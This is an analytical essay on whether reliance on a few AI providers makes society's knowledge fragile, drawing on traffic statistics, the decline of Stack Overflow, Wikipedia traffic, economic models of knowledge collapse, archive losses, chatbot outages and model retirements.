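The route to information was more concentrated before chatbots, when nearly everyone looked things up through Google, but Google's results page used to send readers on to thousands of separately written sites. Battelle (2026), in *Google Encloses The Web*, argues that Google has turned the web into a walled garden since May 2026, when it redesigned its search box to answer on its own page. Traffic figures don't show so complete an enclosure. In September 2026, ordinary search results still sent the thousand most popular websites 28 times as many visits as chatbots did, according to locaihost_data (2026), in *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits from AI*.

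Chatbots supplied 0.52 per cent of those sites' visits. That share could be low because chatbots hardly matter, or because people read the answer and stop there. Similarweb found citations in only about 6.8 per cent of American ChatGPT exchanges in May 2026, up from 1.6 per cent eleven months before, although many of the rest were probably requests for a poem or a computer program, which need no source.

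### Beneath the brands

All these figures count products, but different products can share a model. For example, Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. Counting all of Copilot's website visits as OpenAI's lowers the effective number for May 2026 from 2.8 to 2.6.

Several seemingly separate sources can rely on Google's Gemini models. Suppose an American checks a fact about a federal programme by asking Siri on an iPhone, searching Google, opening the Gemini app and visiting America.gov. Google's summaries and the Gemini app both use Gemini models, and America.gov uses Gemini alongside Grok. In January 2026, Apple chose Gemini as the basis for the next version of Apple Intelligence, the AI features behind Siri, PPC Land reported. Once that version is in use, the four answers may match because they all come from the same model.

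Siri might keep working during an outage at Google's data centres, because Apple planned to run the adapted models on its own devices and servers. But a mistake that Gemini learned in training could appear in all four replies.

Most AI companies rent at least some of their computers from cloud companies, which own the data centres. Anthropic runs Claude partly on Google's cloud and partly on Amazon's. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's for years and added Google's in 2025. Using several clouds protects each company against the loss of any one of them, provided that the others have spare capacity. But it also means that Google supplies computing to both of its main rivals, so the three largest chatbots share a supplier even though market-share tables list them as separate providers.

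The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the processors that run AI models, and Google and Amazon design their own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all three. If chip production halted, chatbots would keep working at first because the installed machines would still run. But providers would find it harder to replace worn-out machines or take on new users. The shortage would affect all providers together, whereas the failure of a cloud region has immediate but usually local effects.

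To look things up on the web, a chatbot also depends on a search index, a constantly updated catalogue of pages, and few companies can afford to maintain a large one. Microsoft's Bing index has long supplied smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo. When Bing broke down in May 2024, DuckDuckGo and ChatGPT's web search stopped working too. Jarboe (2026) reports in *The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* that American traffic to Bing's own site has since fallen by half in a year. If Microsoft decided that the index no longer paid for itself, people who had never visited Bing would be affected.

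The models' training data also overlaps. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes copies of billions of web pages, which developers have used to train many language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3. Companies also collect pages themselves, so their models do not depend entirely on this collection. But models trained on the same pages may have learned the same errors.

AI companies seldom publish how much of their traffic each cloud or index handles, so no one can work out an effective number for most of these layers. The effective number for products is therefore an upper limit on how many independent sources a user has, and the true figure could be much lower.

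### Popularity and dependence

A service can dominate its market without people depending on it, as with the printed encyclopedia that every town had. The test of dependence is whether users who lose the service find the answer elsewhere, settle for a worse one or give up.

Let *q* be the share of a society's questions that people take to one provider, and *d* the share of those that they could no longer answer and check without it. The loss to society is *q* × *d*. In an invented example, a chatbot handles 20 per cent of all questions and has no good substitute for 5 per cent of those, which puts 1 per cent of all questions at risk. A specialist service that handles only 2 per cent of questions, but has no good substitute for 80 per cent of them, puts 1.6 per cent at risk, even though it would not appear in any ranking of popular products.

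There is good evidence that *d* is low for many everyday questions. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* cites Pew figures showing that 44 per cent of American adults use ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Copilot and 14 per cent Meta AI. These total 99 per cent, but only 49 per cent of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has about two of these four leading brands. People also switch. According to The American Bazaar, many uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Department of Defense.

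The supply side is just as unsettled, with the lead among the top models changing hands every few months. A marginal company can become a serious alternative within a year. Visits to Claude rose by 540 per cent, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Models with open weights are some months behind the leaders, so even if every leading company failed, the world would not be back where it was in 2022, as long as somebody had the machines to run the open models.

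Most people also still use sources other than chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 54 per cent got news from social media and video sites, 52 per cent from television and 51 per cent from news organisations' own sites and apps (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026). AI tools account for less than 2 per cent of desktop web visits in the United States and Europe, according to PPC Land. Similarweb's data also suggest that people are adding AI search to their use of Google rather than giving Google up (Jarboe, *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*, 2026). These findings weaken the claim that people depend on chatbots, but do less to weaken the claim that they depend on Google. This reasoning also holds only if the other sources stay in good condition.

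Premise 1 is therefore true of AI answers, which come from a few companies. It is not yet true of knowledge in general, though it is becoming truer. Half of American adults don't use chatbots, but they could still read these companies' AI summaries when they search.

Alternatives also offer less protection if everyone needs them at once. If ChatGPT, which receives 55.5 per cent of chatbot visits, disappeared and all its users moved to other chatbots, those would have to handle more than twice their normal traffic. One company's failure could then overload the rest. Linked failures of this kind also make extra copies of a file less useful.

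Surveys can't measure *d* very well, because people are poor judges of what they would do without a service they have. In the Reuters Institute survey, 24 per cent of those who used chatbots for news said one reason was that chatbots are the first place they go for most things, but they may also use other sources. An hour-long outage is not a much better test, since most questions can wait an hour. A withdrawal lasting several weeks would be much more informative, if researchers recorded where people took their questions, how many they gave up on and how often the substitute was right.

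## Whether public sources are weakening, and what only providers hold

A provider's failure does little harm if people can find the same answers elsewhere. Premise 2 is that this is getting harder, because other sources are weakening and some knowledge is held only by the providers. How far that is true depends on the kind of knowledge. For example, a provider's bankruptcy could leave every encyclopedia article intact but destroy a discovery the company had not yet published.

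### Four kinds of knowledge

*Published knowledge*, such as court judgments and textbooks, is recorded outside the provider. People who lose access to a model can still find this knowledge, but the search takes longer.

*Private answers* are answers that people used to get from each other in public and now get from a chatbot. When a programmer asked about a bug on a forum, the solution stayed there for the next person with the same bug. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, only the provider has a record of the exchange.

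*In-house results* are what a company's models have found and the company has not published, including the record of everything that didn't work.

*Lapsed skill* is an ability people no longer practise because a machine does the work for them. A library can't store a skill, and recovering one takes as long as training someone.

One discovery can involve all of these. Suppose a company's unreleased model proves a famous conjecture. At first the proof is an in-house result, and a fire at the company could destroy it. Then the company publishes it as a file for a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of an argument. The proof is now published knowledge, and it is unusually safe because any library can keep the file and the checking program. Anyone can rerun the check without trusting the company, even if the company has deleted the model.

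If the model became unavailable, mathematicians would lose its ability to find the next proof. That ability depends on weights that only the company has, and perhaps on what its staff learned from failed attempts. Mathematicians would have to rely on their own methods and any other models they could get. They would manage well if they had stayed in practice and studied the published proof closely enough to reuse its ideas. They might not have done this, because a computer can certify a proof that nobody can explain.

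### Questions that people no longer ask in public

The best evidence on private answers comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Its users asked 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which uses data from the site's database.

AI can't have caused the whole decline, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. By then the number of questions asked each year had already fallen from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million, and many users blamed hostile moderators. In 2025 the site received 108,981 questions. It would have received about 1.05 million if the earlier decline, which averaged about 8 per cent a year, had continued, and about 820,000 if questions had kept falling at the 2020 to 2022 rate of about 15 per cent a year.

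Extending a trend doesn't rule out another cause that started at the same time. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, therefore compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, chosen because ChatGPT is not officially available in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free ChatGPT of the time was poor at mathematics. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes common to all the sites. Relative to the other four, Stack Overflow had 15 per cent fewer posts on average over the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and 25 per cent fewer by the end of that period. The true effect was probably larger, because some people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT.

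Researchers disagree about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among beginners and experts, and that the votes posts received did not change. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that users with newer accounts were the most likely to stop posting. They also estimated that the site lost about a million visitors a day, or 12 per cent, which suggests that people were also reading it less.

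The questions still posted on Stack Overflow are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Easier questions disappeared mainly from topics on which Stack Overflow already had a lot of material for models to learn from. The mix of topics had not shifted in this way between 2019 and 2022.

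Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the whole site followed the Python pattern, advanced questions fell from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. This loss matters more than the loss of easy questions, because the archive already contains many answers to most easy questions about old tools, while a hard question about a new tool may have no public answer.

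Public question-asking has held up much better on Reddit. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, such as legal or medical advice, with 90 hobby communities of similar size. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, advice posts rose by 5.1 per cent relative to hobby posts. The margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

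Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and its true effect had to be zero. They found that an existing decline can be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. Communities where people ask questions out of idle curiosity lost 18 per cent of their posts after the launch, but they had already been losing 18 per cent a year before it. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that a decline of this size could have produced any of the published estimates, including the 25 per cent for Stack Overflow. That is possible for the first six months, but not for the years that followed. At 18 per cent a year, Stack Overflow would have had 55 per cent as many questions in 2025 as in 2022, and it had 8 per cent.

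AI-written posts might be hiding a fall in human ones on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this with programs that detect machine-written text, and found that the share of AI-written posts had risen only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. They are less sure about replies, because their detectors could not reliably recognise those written by two of the four models they tried.

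Burtch and colleagues also found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, and suggest that social ties keep people there. If so, sites that people visited only for answers are most at risk.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia had about 8 per cent fewer human page views in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Wikimedia Foundation figures cited by the Pew Research Center. The foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, attributes the fall to AI and social media. It calculated the figure after finding that a surge of apparently human visitors around May came from disguised bots, as Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains. Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, puts page views 9 per cent below their 2016 level, although the internet has grown by 83 per cent since then. If the two counts are comparable, page views were almost flat from 2016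 to 2024, so Wikipedia's share of a growing internet was shrinking well before its page views began to fall.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives a more careful estimate of the effect of one cause, Google's AI summaries. Google made these standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. The paper uses this gap to compare about 500,000 English articles with their German versions.

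| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

Search visits to the German articles fell by 11 per cent, even though most of their readers didn't yet get summaries by default. Dividing the English ratio, 0.843, by the German ratio, 0.892, removes the decline common to both and leaves 0.945, so the summaries reduced search visits to the English articles by about 5.5 per cent. The same comparison with French gives 4.8 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

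About two-thirds of the fall in English Wikipedia's traffic therefore had causes that also affected German Wikipedia, such as the time of year. Chatbots may be among them, since Germans use them too, and the method can't detect an effect that both editions share. Summaries must also reduce traffic from the searches that show them by more than 5 per cent, because only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some queries. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

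Losing readers weakens an encyclopedia only if it also loses the people who write and pay for it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation warned of this, but so far there is little sign of it in the editing. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Over those years, editors discussed articles and set rules less, relative to how much they wrote, and a shrinking core did a growing share of that coordination. ChatGPT's release brought some short-term changes but hardly altered these trends. Wikipedia's dependence on a small group of volunteers is a weakness, but it began long before ChatGPT. Editors have also defended the encyclopedia's human authorship by deciding in March 2026 to block AI-written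 content.

### Publishers, crawlers and archives

Sites funded by advertising lose money when fewer people visit. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 people who used Google through the Chrome browser. When an AI summary appeared, they clicked on ordinary results 39.8 per cent less often, and they rated their searches no better. Because the experiment was randomised, older trends can't explain the difference. In the United States, 43 per cent of searches show a summary. If those searches used to lead to as many clicks as others, publishers would lose about 17 per cent of their clicks from Google overall (0.43 × 0.398 ≈ 0.17).

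Some sites have already closed. PPC Land lists Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site that shut down after 21 years, and the German digital subsidiary of the Bauer Media Group, which named lost clicks from AI summaries as one of three reasons for closing. A few closures don't establish a trend, and some sites gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research finding that Google's summaries, which often link to Reddit, increased comments there. They also point out that publishers had earlier feared Google News, yet it sent them readers, and Spanish news sites lost visits when it closed in Spain. But unlike Google News, which gave people a list of links, a summary often gives them a reason not to click.

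For thirty years most websites let search engines copy their pages for free, because the search engines sent readers back. That arrangement has begun to collapse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Crawlers Are Reshaping The Web, Threatening Quality Of Online Information* (2026). Site owners can respond by blocking crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically. They usually mean to block AI companies, but web archives copy pages in the same way and may lose access too.

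In August 2025, Reddit began to block the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the best-known public collection of old web pages, from most of its site because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Reddit also licenses its posts to AI companies, for $36 million in one recent quarter, according to PPC Land. If more sites did the same, gradually only the owners of published knowledge and a few paying providers would hold it. Reddit's case alone doesn't show how common this is, and others also keep copies of its posts. Ibrahim and Zaki got their data from a separate archive called Arctic Shift.

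### How shared knowledge could run down

All these losses would be harmless if something else replaced what people used to contribute. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which nothing does. In this model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. For example, a doctor who has noted all of a patient's symptoms can do little without understanding the disease.

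Studying a case produces knowledge about the patient and general insight together. The doctor studies the case to treat the patient, and any general insight is a by-product that mostly benefits other people. An AI that gives good advice about the patient therefore removes the doctor's main reason to study, and the general insight is lost too.

To see when this becomes dangerous, let *X* be the stock of general knowledge and *Y* a person's knowledge of the case. Acemoglu and colleagues measure both as precision, which is higher when errors are smaller. For a person who makes an effort *e*,

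*Y* = *Y*₀ + *be* + *τ*

where *Y*₀ is what the person knew already, *b* is how much a unit of effort teaches and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI. Effort costs *e*^*α*/*α*, with *α* greater than 1, so each additional hour is more tiring than the last. People stop when a little more effort would cost as much as it gained them:

*k* · *G*(*X*) · *g*(*Y*) = *e*^(*α*−1)

Here *k* is a constant, *G*(*X*) is the chance of getting the general part right, and *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more precision would improve the chance of getting the case right. Extra precision helps less when someone already understands the case well, so *g* falls as *Y* rises. A more accurate AI raises *Y* and so reduces effort, while more general knowledge increases effort because it makes the details of a case more useful.

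If *I* people pool what they learn, together they add *cIe* to the stock, where *c* is a constant. Meanwhile the world changes and some old knowledge becomes obsolete, at a rate given by Σ². The next generation's stock, *X*′, follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *cIe*) + Σ²

When *X* is small, the stock holds steady only if *cIe* is about Σ²*X*², so the effort needed is proportional to *X*². The effort people actually make depends on *G*(*X*), which is proportional to the square root of *X* in this range. Solving the earlier equation for *e* shows that this effort is proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2), where *ε* = 1/(*α* − 1) is the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent.

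Suppose the stock shrinks to a tenth of its size. The effort needed to maintain it then falls to a hundredth of what it was. The stock recovers if *ε* is below 4 and drains away if *ε* is above 4. For example, when *ε* is 2, people still make a tenth of their former effort, which is more than enough, but when *ε* is 6, they make only a thousandth, which is too little.

When *ε* is below 4, better AI reduces the stock of general knowledge but can't cause a self-reinforcing collapse. When *ε* is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it, but one that starts below a certain threshold loses it all. More accurate AI raises that threshold, and beyond a critical accuracy the stock collapses whatever its starting level. As AI improves, people benefit at first, then lose more from the decline in general knowledge than they gain from better advice.

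Better pooling has the opposite effect. When *I* is larger, the same effort teaches more people, the stock rises and the threshold falls. But in very large pools, the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable grows only with the logarithm of *I*, so each tenfold increase in *I* raises that accuracy by the same amount.

The basic version assumes that people keep sharing what they find out. Matters get worse if someone works hard on a problem but tells only the chatbot whether the solution worked. A provider that trained on these conversations might pool them better than any forum could, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that such data belong to the company. General knowledge could then keep growing while society became more fragile, because one firm would hold that knowledge.

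### Objections to the collapse

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the mechanism is plausible but note that nobody has measured the elasticity it depends on, which is how much less effort people put into learning as AI improves. This probably varies widely. Doctors have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep studying however good the AI is, while someone fixing a home printer will stop as soon as it works.

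They also object that AI can add to general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this. If machines contribute a constant flow of new knowledge, as they can in fields like formal proof where a computer can check the result, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, although better AI still lowers it. Kallel and El Louadi instead assume that this contribution grows as the machines become more accurate, in which case the stock may rise. The objection is strong if companies publish what their models find, since results kept in-house add nothing to the public stock.

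In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the assumption that everyone learns for the same reason. Some experienced people, whom Robbins compares to grandmothers, preserve and pass on knowledge because that is their role. Even a few of them would keep the stock of knowledge above zero. But experts do not always keep contributing as much as before. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that Stack Overflow users who had posted more than a hundred times cut back about as much as novices.

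Kallel and El Louadi add that people have feared for the human mind since Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and that those fears proved exaggerated. They concede that writing stored the results of thinking, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. They also complain that the model includes the old skills people lose but not the new ones they gain, such as judging a machine's work. They think one of its proposed remedies, deliberately making AI advice less accurate, is unlikely to be adopted because no company wants to make its own product worse.

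Their most useful suggestion is to check whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing what they know. It should if shared knowledge is really eroding, but it need not if people have only moved their discussions elsewhere. In programming, models have become much better while Stack Overflow has emptied. This is evidence against the collapse, but in programming a model can run its own answer to see whether it works, so the result may not carry over to tenancy law or gardening.

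There is even less direct evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI. Kallel and El Louadi cite a laboratory study in which most people who had written essays with AI couldn't quote from them afterwards. When the AI users later wrote without help, they did worse than people who had never used it. The study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute what its brain measurements mean.

### The books are still there

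The most obvious objection to premise 2 is that the books and web pages still exist. This is largely right for published knowledge. Stack Overflow's 24 million questions and 36 million answers remain online, under licences that let anyone copy them, and no AI company's bankruptcy would remove them. But a source can replace a chatbot only if people can find it, somebody pays for it and somebody keeps it up to date.

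Public sources are still relatively easy to find. Ordinary search results send the largest websites far more visitors than chatbots do, so people still use the links under Google's summaries. The danger is greater when a small site blocks web archives and later closes, because its pages may then disappear altogether.

Funding looks worse, because the best experiment shows a large loss of clicks and many reference sites depend on clicks for all their income. Wikipedia is safer because it relies on donations, although donors may forget a site they no longer visit.

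Public sources differ most in how well they are kept up to date. Volunteers still maintain Wikipedia, but Stack Overflow received 12,322 questions in the first seven months of 2026, fewer than it used to get in three days, so its archive increasingly describes the tools of a few years ago. If programmers lost their AI models in 2030, they would still have excellent public information about the software of 2022. For newer software, they would have the manuals, which companies have good reason to keep writing, but not the thousands of small corrections that users once added in public.

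The first half of premise 2 is therefore true of some sources but not yet of most. The second half is harder to judge, because only the providers could list what they alone hold. That list would certainly include unpublished results and the ability to produce more of them. It would also include billions of private conversations, though nobody outside the companies can tell how many contain anything that a good library lacks.

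## How people lose access when an institution fails or withdraws

The simplest event that premise 3 covers is a loss of access, in which people can no longer use a text, dataset or model that still exists or existed until recently.

Losses of access differ in how long they last and whom they affect. A broken data centre may shut out everyone for an afternoon. A government that blocks a website shuts out one country, perhaps for years, and a company that raises its prices shuts out the customers who can't pay. If the last copy of something disappears, everyone loses it for good.

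Headlines understate how much the duration of a loss matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of a society's questions depend on a chatbot, and the chatbot is down for 22 hours a year. By the measure of fragility used earlier, this equals about 13 minutes a year without any answers. If one question in ten thousand instead becomes unanswerable for ten years, the total loss equals nearly nine hours, about forty times the loss from a year of chatbot outages.

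AI companies have existed for too short a time to show what happens over decades. Journals, websites and libraries have a longer record.

### Journals and web pages

Because open-access journals are free to read online, libraries don't pay for them and have less reason to make sure they can still read them later. In *Open is not forever*, Laakso, Matthias and Jahn (2020) found 174 open-access journals that vanished from the web between 2000 and 2019. They looked for titles that had dropped out of journal directories from one edition to a later one, then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to confirm that each journal had once existed. They counted a journal as vanished if less than half of its volumes were still openly available.

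Of the 174 journals, 154 had disappeared completely. Libraries held printed issues of seven others, subscription services had parts of six more, and a few issues of the remaining seven were still on the web.

On average, these journals published for about six years and stayed online for another two after they stopped. Half were affiliated with a university, a scholarly society or another research organisation, so academic backing did not guarantee survival. Laakso and colleagues also found almost 900 journals that had stopped publishing but were still online, which they consider likely to disappear next.

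Dark archives are meant to prevent such losses by copying a journal while it is still running and opening the copy to readers if the publisher's own site fails. By 2020 the dark archive CLOCKSS had opened 64 of its 26,000 titles, or 0.25 per cent, and another, Portico, had opened 138 of 33,803, or 0.4 per cent. The 174 vanished journals are equal in number to 1.2 per cent of the open-access journals in the main directory in 2019, and Laakso and colleagues think they missed many other vanished journals. They suspect that the archives mostly protect established publishers, whose journals were the least likely to vanish.

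*Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved* (Eve, 2024) searched the catalogues of eight archives for 7.4 million scholarly works. At least one archive had 58 per cent of them, and none had 28 per cent. The study excluded the rest, mainly because they were too recent or weren't journal articles. The 28 per cent have no known backup in those archives if their publishers fail, though publishers may still have them online and the study did not count copies in universities' own repositories. Each work had a DOI, a permanent identifier that can redirect readers when an article moves to a new address, but a DOI can't restore access if no copy is left.

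Ordinary web pages disappear much faster. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) sampled pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of all the sampled pages and 38 per cent of those from 2013 no longer opened. In most cases somebody had removed the page from a website that still worked, according to the findings quoted in *New Report From Pew Research* (Price, 2024). Most of these losses therefore did not require a bankruptcy or disaster.

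Many dead pages survive as copies. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* describes a search for Pew's 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine. It found that 26 per cent of the addresses were dead, including 16 per cent that had a copy in the archive and about 10 per cent that did not. Older pages fared worse. Of those from 2013, 38 per cent were dead, and the archive had copies of fewer than half of these. The results somewhat overstate how well the archive preserves recent pages, because it had loaded them from Common Crawl, the collection from which Pew drew much of its sample. Another 18 per cent of all the addresses still worked but had no copy in the archive, so an owner could end access to any of these pages by taking it down.

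### Attacks and a change of government

The Internet Archive is itself a single institution. In October 2024 attackers flooded its website with traffic and stole the details of 31 million user accounts. The stored pages were undamaged, but the archive took its services offline, and for several days nobody could use the Wayback Machine. When it returned, it could at first show old pages but not save new ones.

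The British Library took far longer to recover. In October 2023 a criminal group broke into its network, copied staff and user data, encrypted or destroyed many of its servers and demanded a ransom, which the library refused to pay. The library still had safe copies of its digital collections, but for months it had no working system to restore them to. Readers waited eleven weeks for a basic version of the main catalogue, and some online services were still missing more than a year after the attack. The printed books were still on the shelves, but without the catalogue readers had trouble finding out what was there.

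In both attacks, the machines that delivered the content to readers were a single point of failure.

In early 2025, US federal agencies were running normally, but their mission changed. At the end of January, they began taking down thousands of web pages and some data sets to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity. The removed material included health data and treatment guidance that doctors used. Much of the material came back through a court order and the work of people outside government. On 11 February, a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors had sued over. The Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School had been copying the federal data catalogue, data.gov, since 2024, and in February it released copies of more than 311,000 data sets. Volunteers rebuilt EJScreen, an official map of pollution and poverty, from its public data and code.

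People rescued the earlier data sets by copying files, but copying could not keep data up to date. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of weather disasters that had each cost at least a billion dollars. The old figures remained available, but adding new ones required an expert and an organisation to employ that person. The scientist who had run the database moved to Climate Central, a non-profit organisation, which resumed publication that October.

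### Nine manuscripts in a hundred

Medieval manuscripts were lost over several centuries to fires, wars, the dissolution of monasteries, and owners who cut up old parchment to bind new books. *Forgotten books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many chivalric and heroic stories from medieval Europe have been lost, using a method ecologists developed to estimate the number of species they have missed.

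The method starts from rare finds. If many stories survive in only one manuscript, it is likely that many others survive in none. Let *f*₁ be the number of stories that survive in exactly one manuscript and *f*₂ the number that survive in exactly two. The number of lost stories is then at least about

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If 100 stories survived in one manuscript each and 50 in two, for example, Kestemont and colleagues would estimate that at least 100 more had disappeared. They estimate that only about 9 per cent of the manuscripts survive, but about 68 per cent of the stories, because most stories existed in several copies and a story survives if any one of them does.

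To see how much this helps, suppose that every manuscript had an independent 9 per cent chance of surviving. A story with one manuscript would also have a 9 per cent chance, but a story with ten would have a 61 per cent chance (1 − 0.91¹⁰). The total number of manuscripts matters less than how evenly scribes spread their work across stories. With 200 manuscripts of 20 stories, about 12 stories would survive if each had ten manuscripts, but only two or three would survive if one story had 181 and the other 19 had one each.

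Kestemont and colleagues connect this evenness with the better survival of island literatures. They estimate that 81 per cent of Irish stories survive, but only 38 per cent of English ones. One fire could destroy a whole library, so the copies' chances of survival were not independent, and the example exaggerates the protection that ten copies give.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge that people now get from AI. Thousands of websites and several competing models may all have the date of the French Revolution, while a single database holds the maintenance records of a particular dam. Adding another copy of the date doesn't make people any less likely to lose access to those records.

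### How long companies last

Most AI providers are companies, which don't last long compared with libraries. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 and found that their half-life was about ten years. A company's age and industry made little difference to its chance of disappearing in the next year.

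A half-life of ten years means a company has about a 6.7 per cent chance of disappearing in any one year. If the companies behind the three largest chatbots were as likely to disappear as the average listed company, and their fates were independent, there would be a one in eight chance that all three would still exist in ten years.

That is a poor forecast for these companies. Google's owner is among the richest firms in the world, and OpenAI and Anthropic have investors who would lose a great deal if either company closed. More importantly, when a company disappears from the stock market, it is often because another company has bought it. Its customers may notice only a new logo, or the buyer may close the service they used. The half-life is therefore better evidence of how often control of a company changes than of how often services end.

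### Outages

AI services fail often, but usually briefly. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page that tracks user complaints, recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to 3 September 2026. They lasted about an hour on average and 22 hours and 29 minutes in total, so ChatGPT had no recorded incidents for 99.7 per cent of the year. Many of the incidents affected only some users.

In the last of them, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Outages are common, but all three rarely go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 Greenwich time and Grok's at 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed at about 14:43 and recovered at 15:17, but had more errors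 later. Claude's trouble ended at 16:16, and some of Grok's services were down for three and a half hours. All three services therefore had problems at the same time for 34 minutes.

If ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each had ChatGPT's 22.5 hours of trouble a year, and their failures were independent, all three would be in trouble together for about half a second a year. If Claude and Grok failed ten times as often as ChatGPT, the figure would still be under a minute. This calculation spreads outages evenly over the year, but they may bunch in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are changing the software. A single morning of simultaneous trouble is a small sample, but it is still a reason to look for a shared cause.

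The Grok and Claude outages may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said that its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic has been renting Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). But Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue", without saying whose, and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. Nobody has shown that one failure caused the other two. ChatGPT failed last, when people were looking for a substitute for Claude and Grok, but there is no evidence that the extra traffic caused its failure.

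Some users also complained about Google's Gemini that morning, but CircleID points out that Google did not report an incident or list one in its record of past faults. Anyone who tried Gemini could probably still get an answer.

### Retired models

When a company retires a model, customers lose access to it, usually on a date announced in advance. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users protested strongly at the loss of an older model, GPT-4o, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that people were still campaigning for its return eight months later, and that some were asking OpenAI to at least publish the weights.

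A similar dispute began in November, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Users called the change painful and said its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

These protests are weak evidence of lost knowledge. Many of GPT-4o's supporters miss its manner. One wrote, in a post quoted by 凤凰网, that understanding a person in real time is priceless. Someone wanting to learn how a kidney works will usually do better with a newer model. The companies also rarely delete the models they retire. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) found that some keep running out of public view and that at least one company keeps its old models in storage. Most retirements are therefore reversible, but only by the provider.

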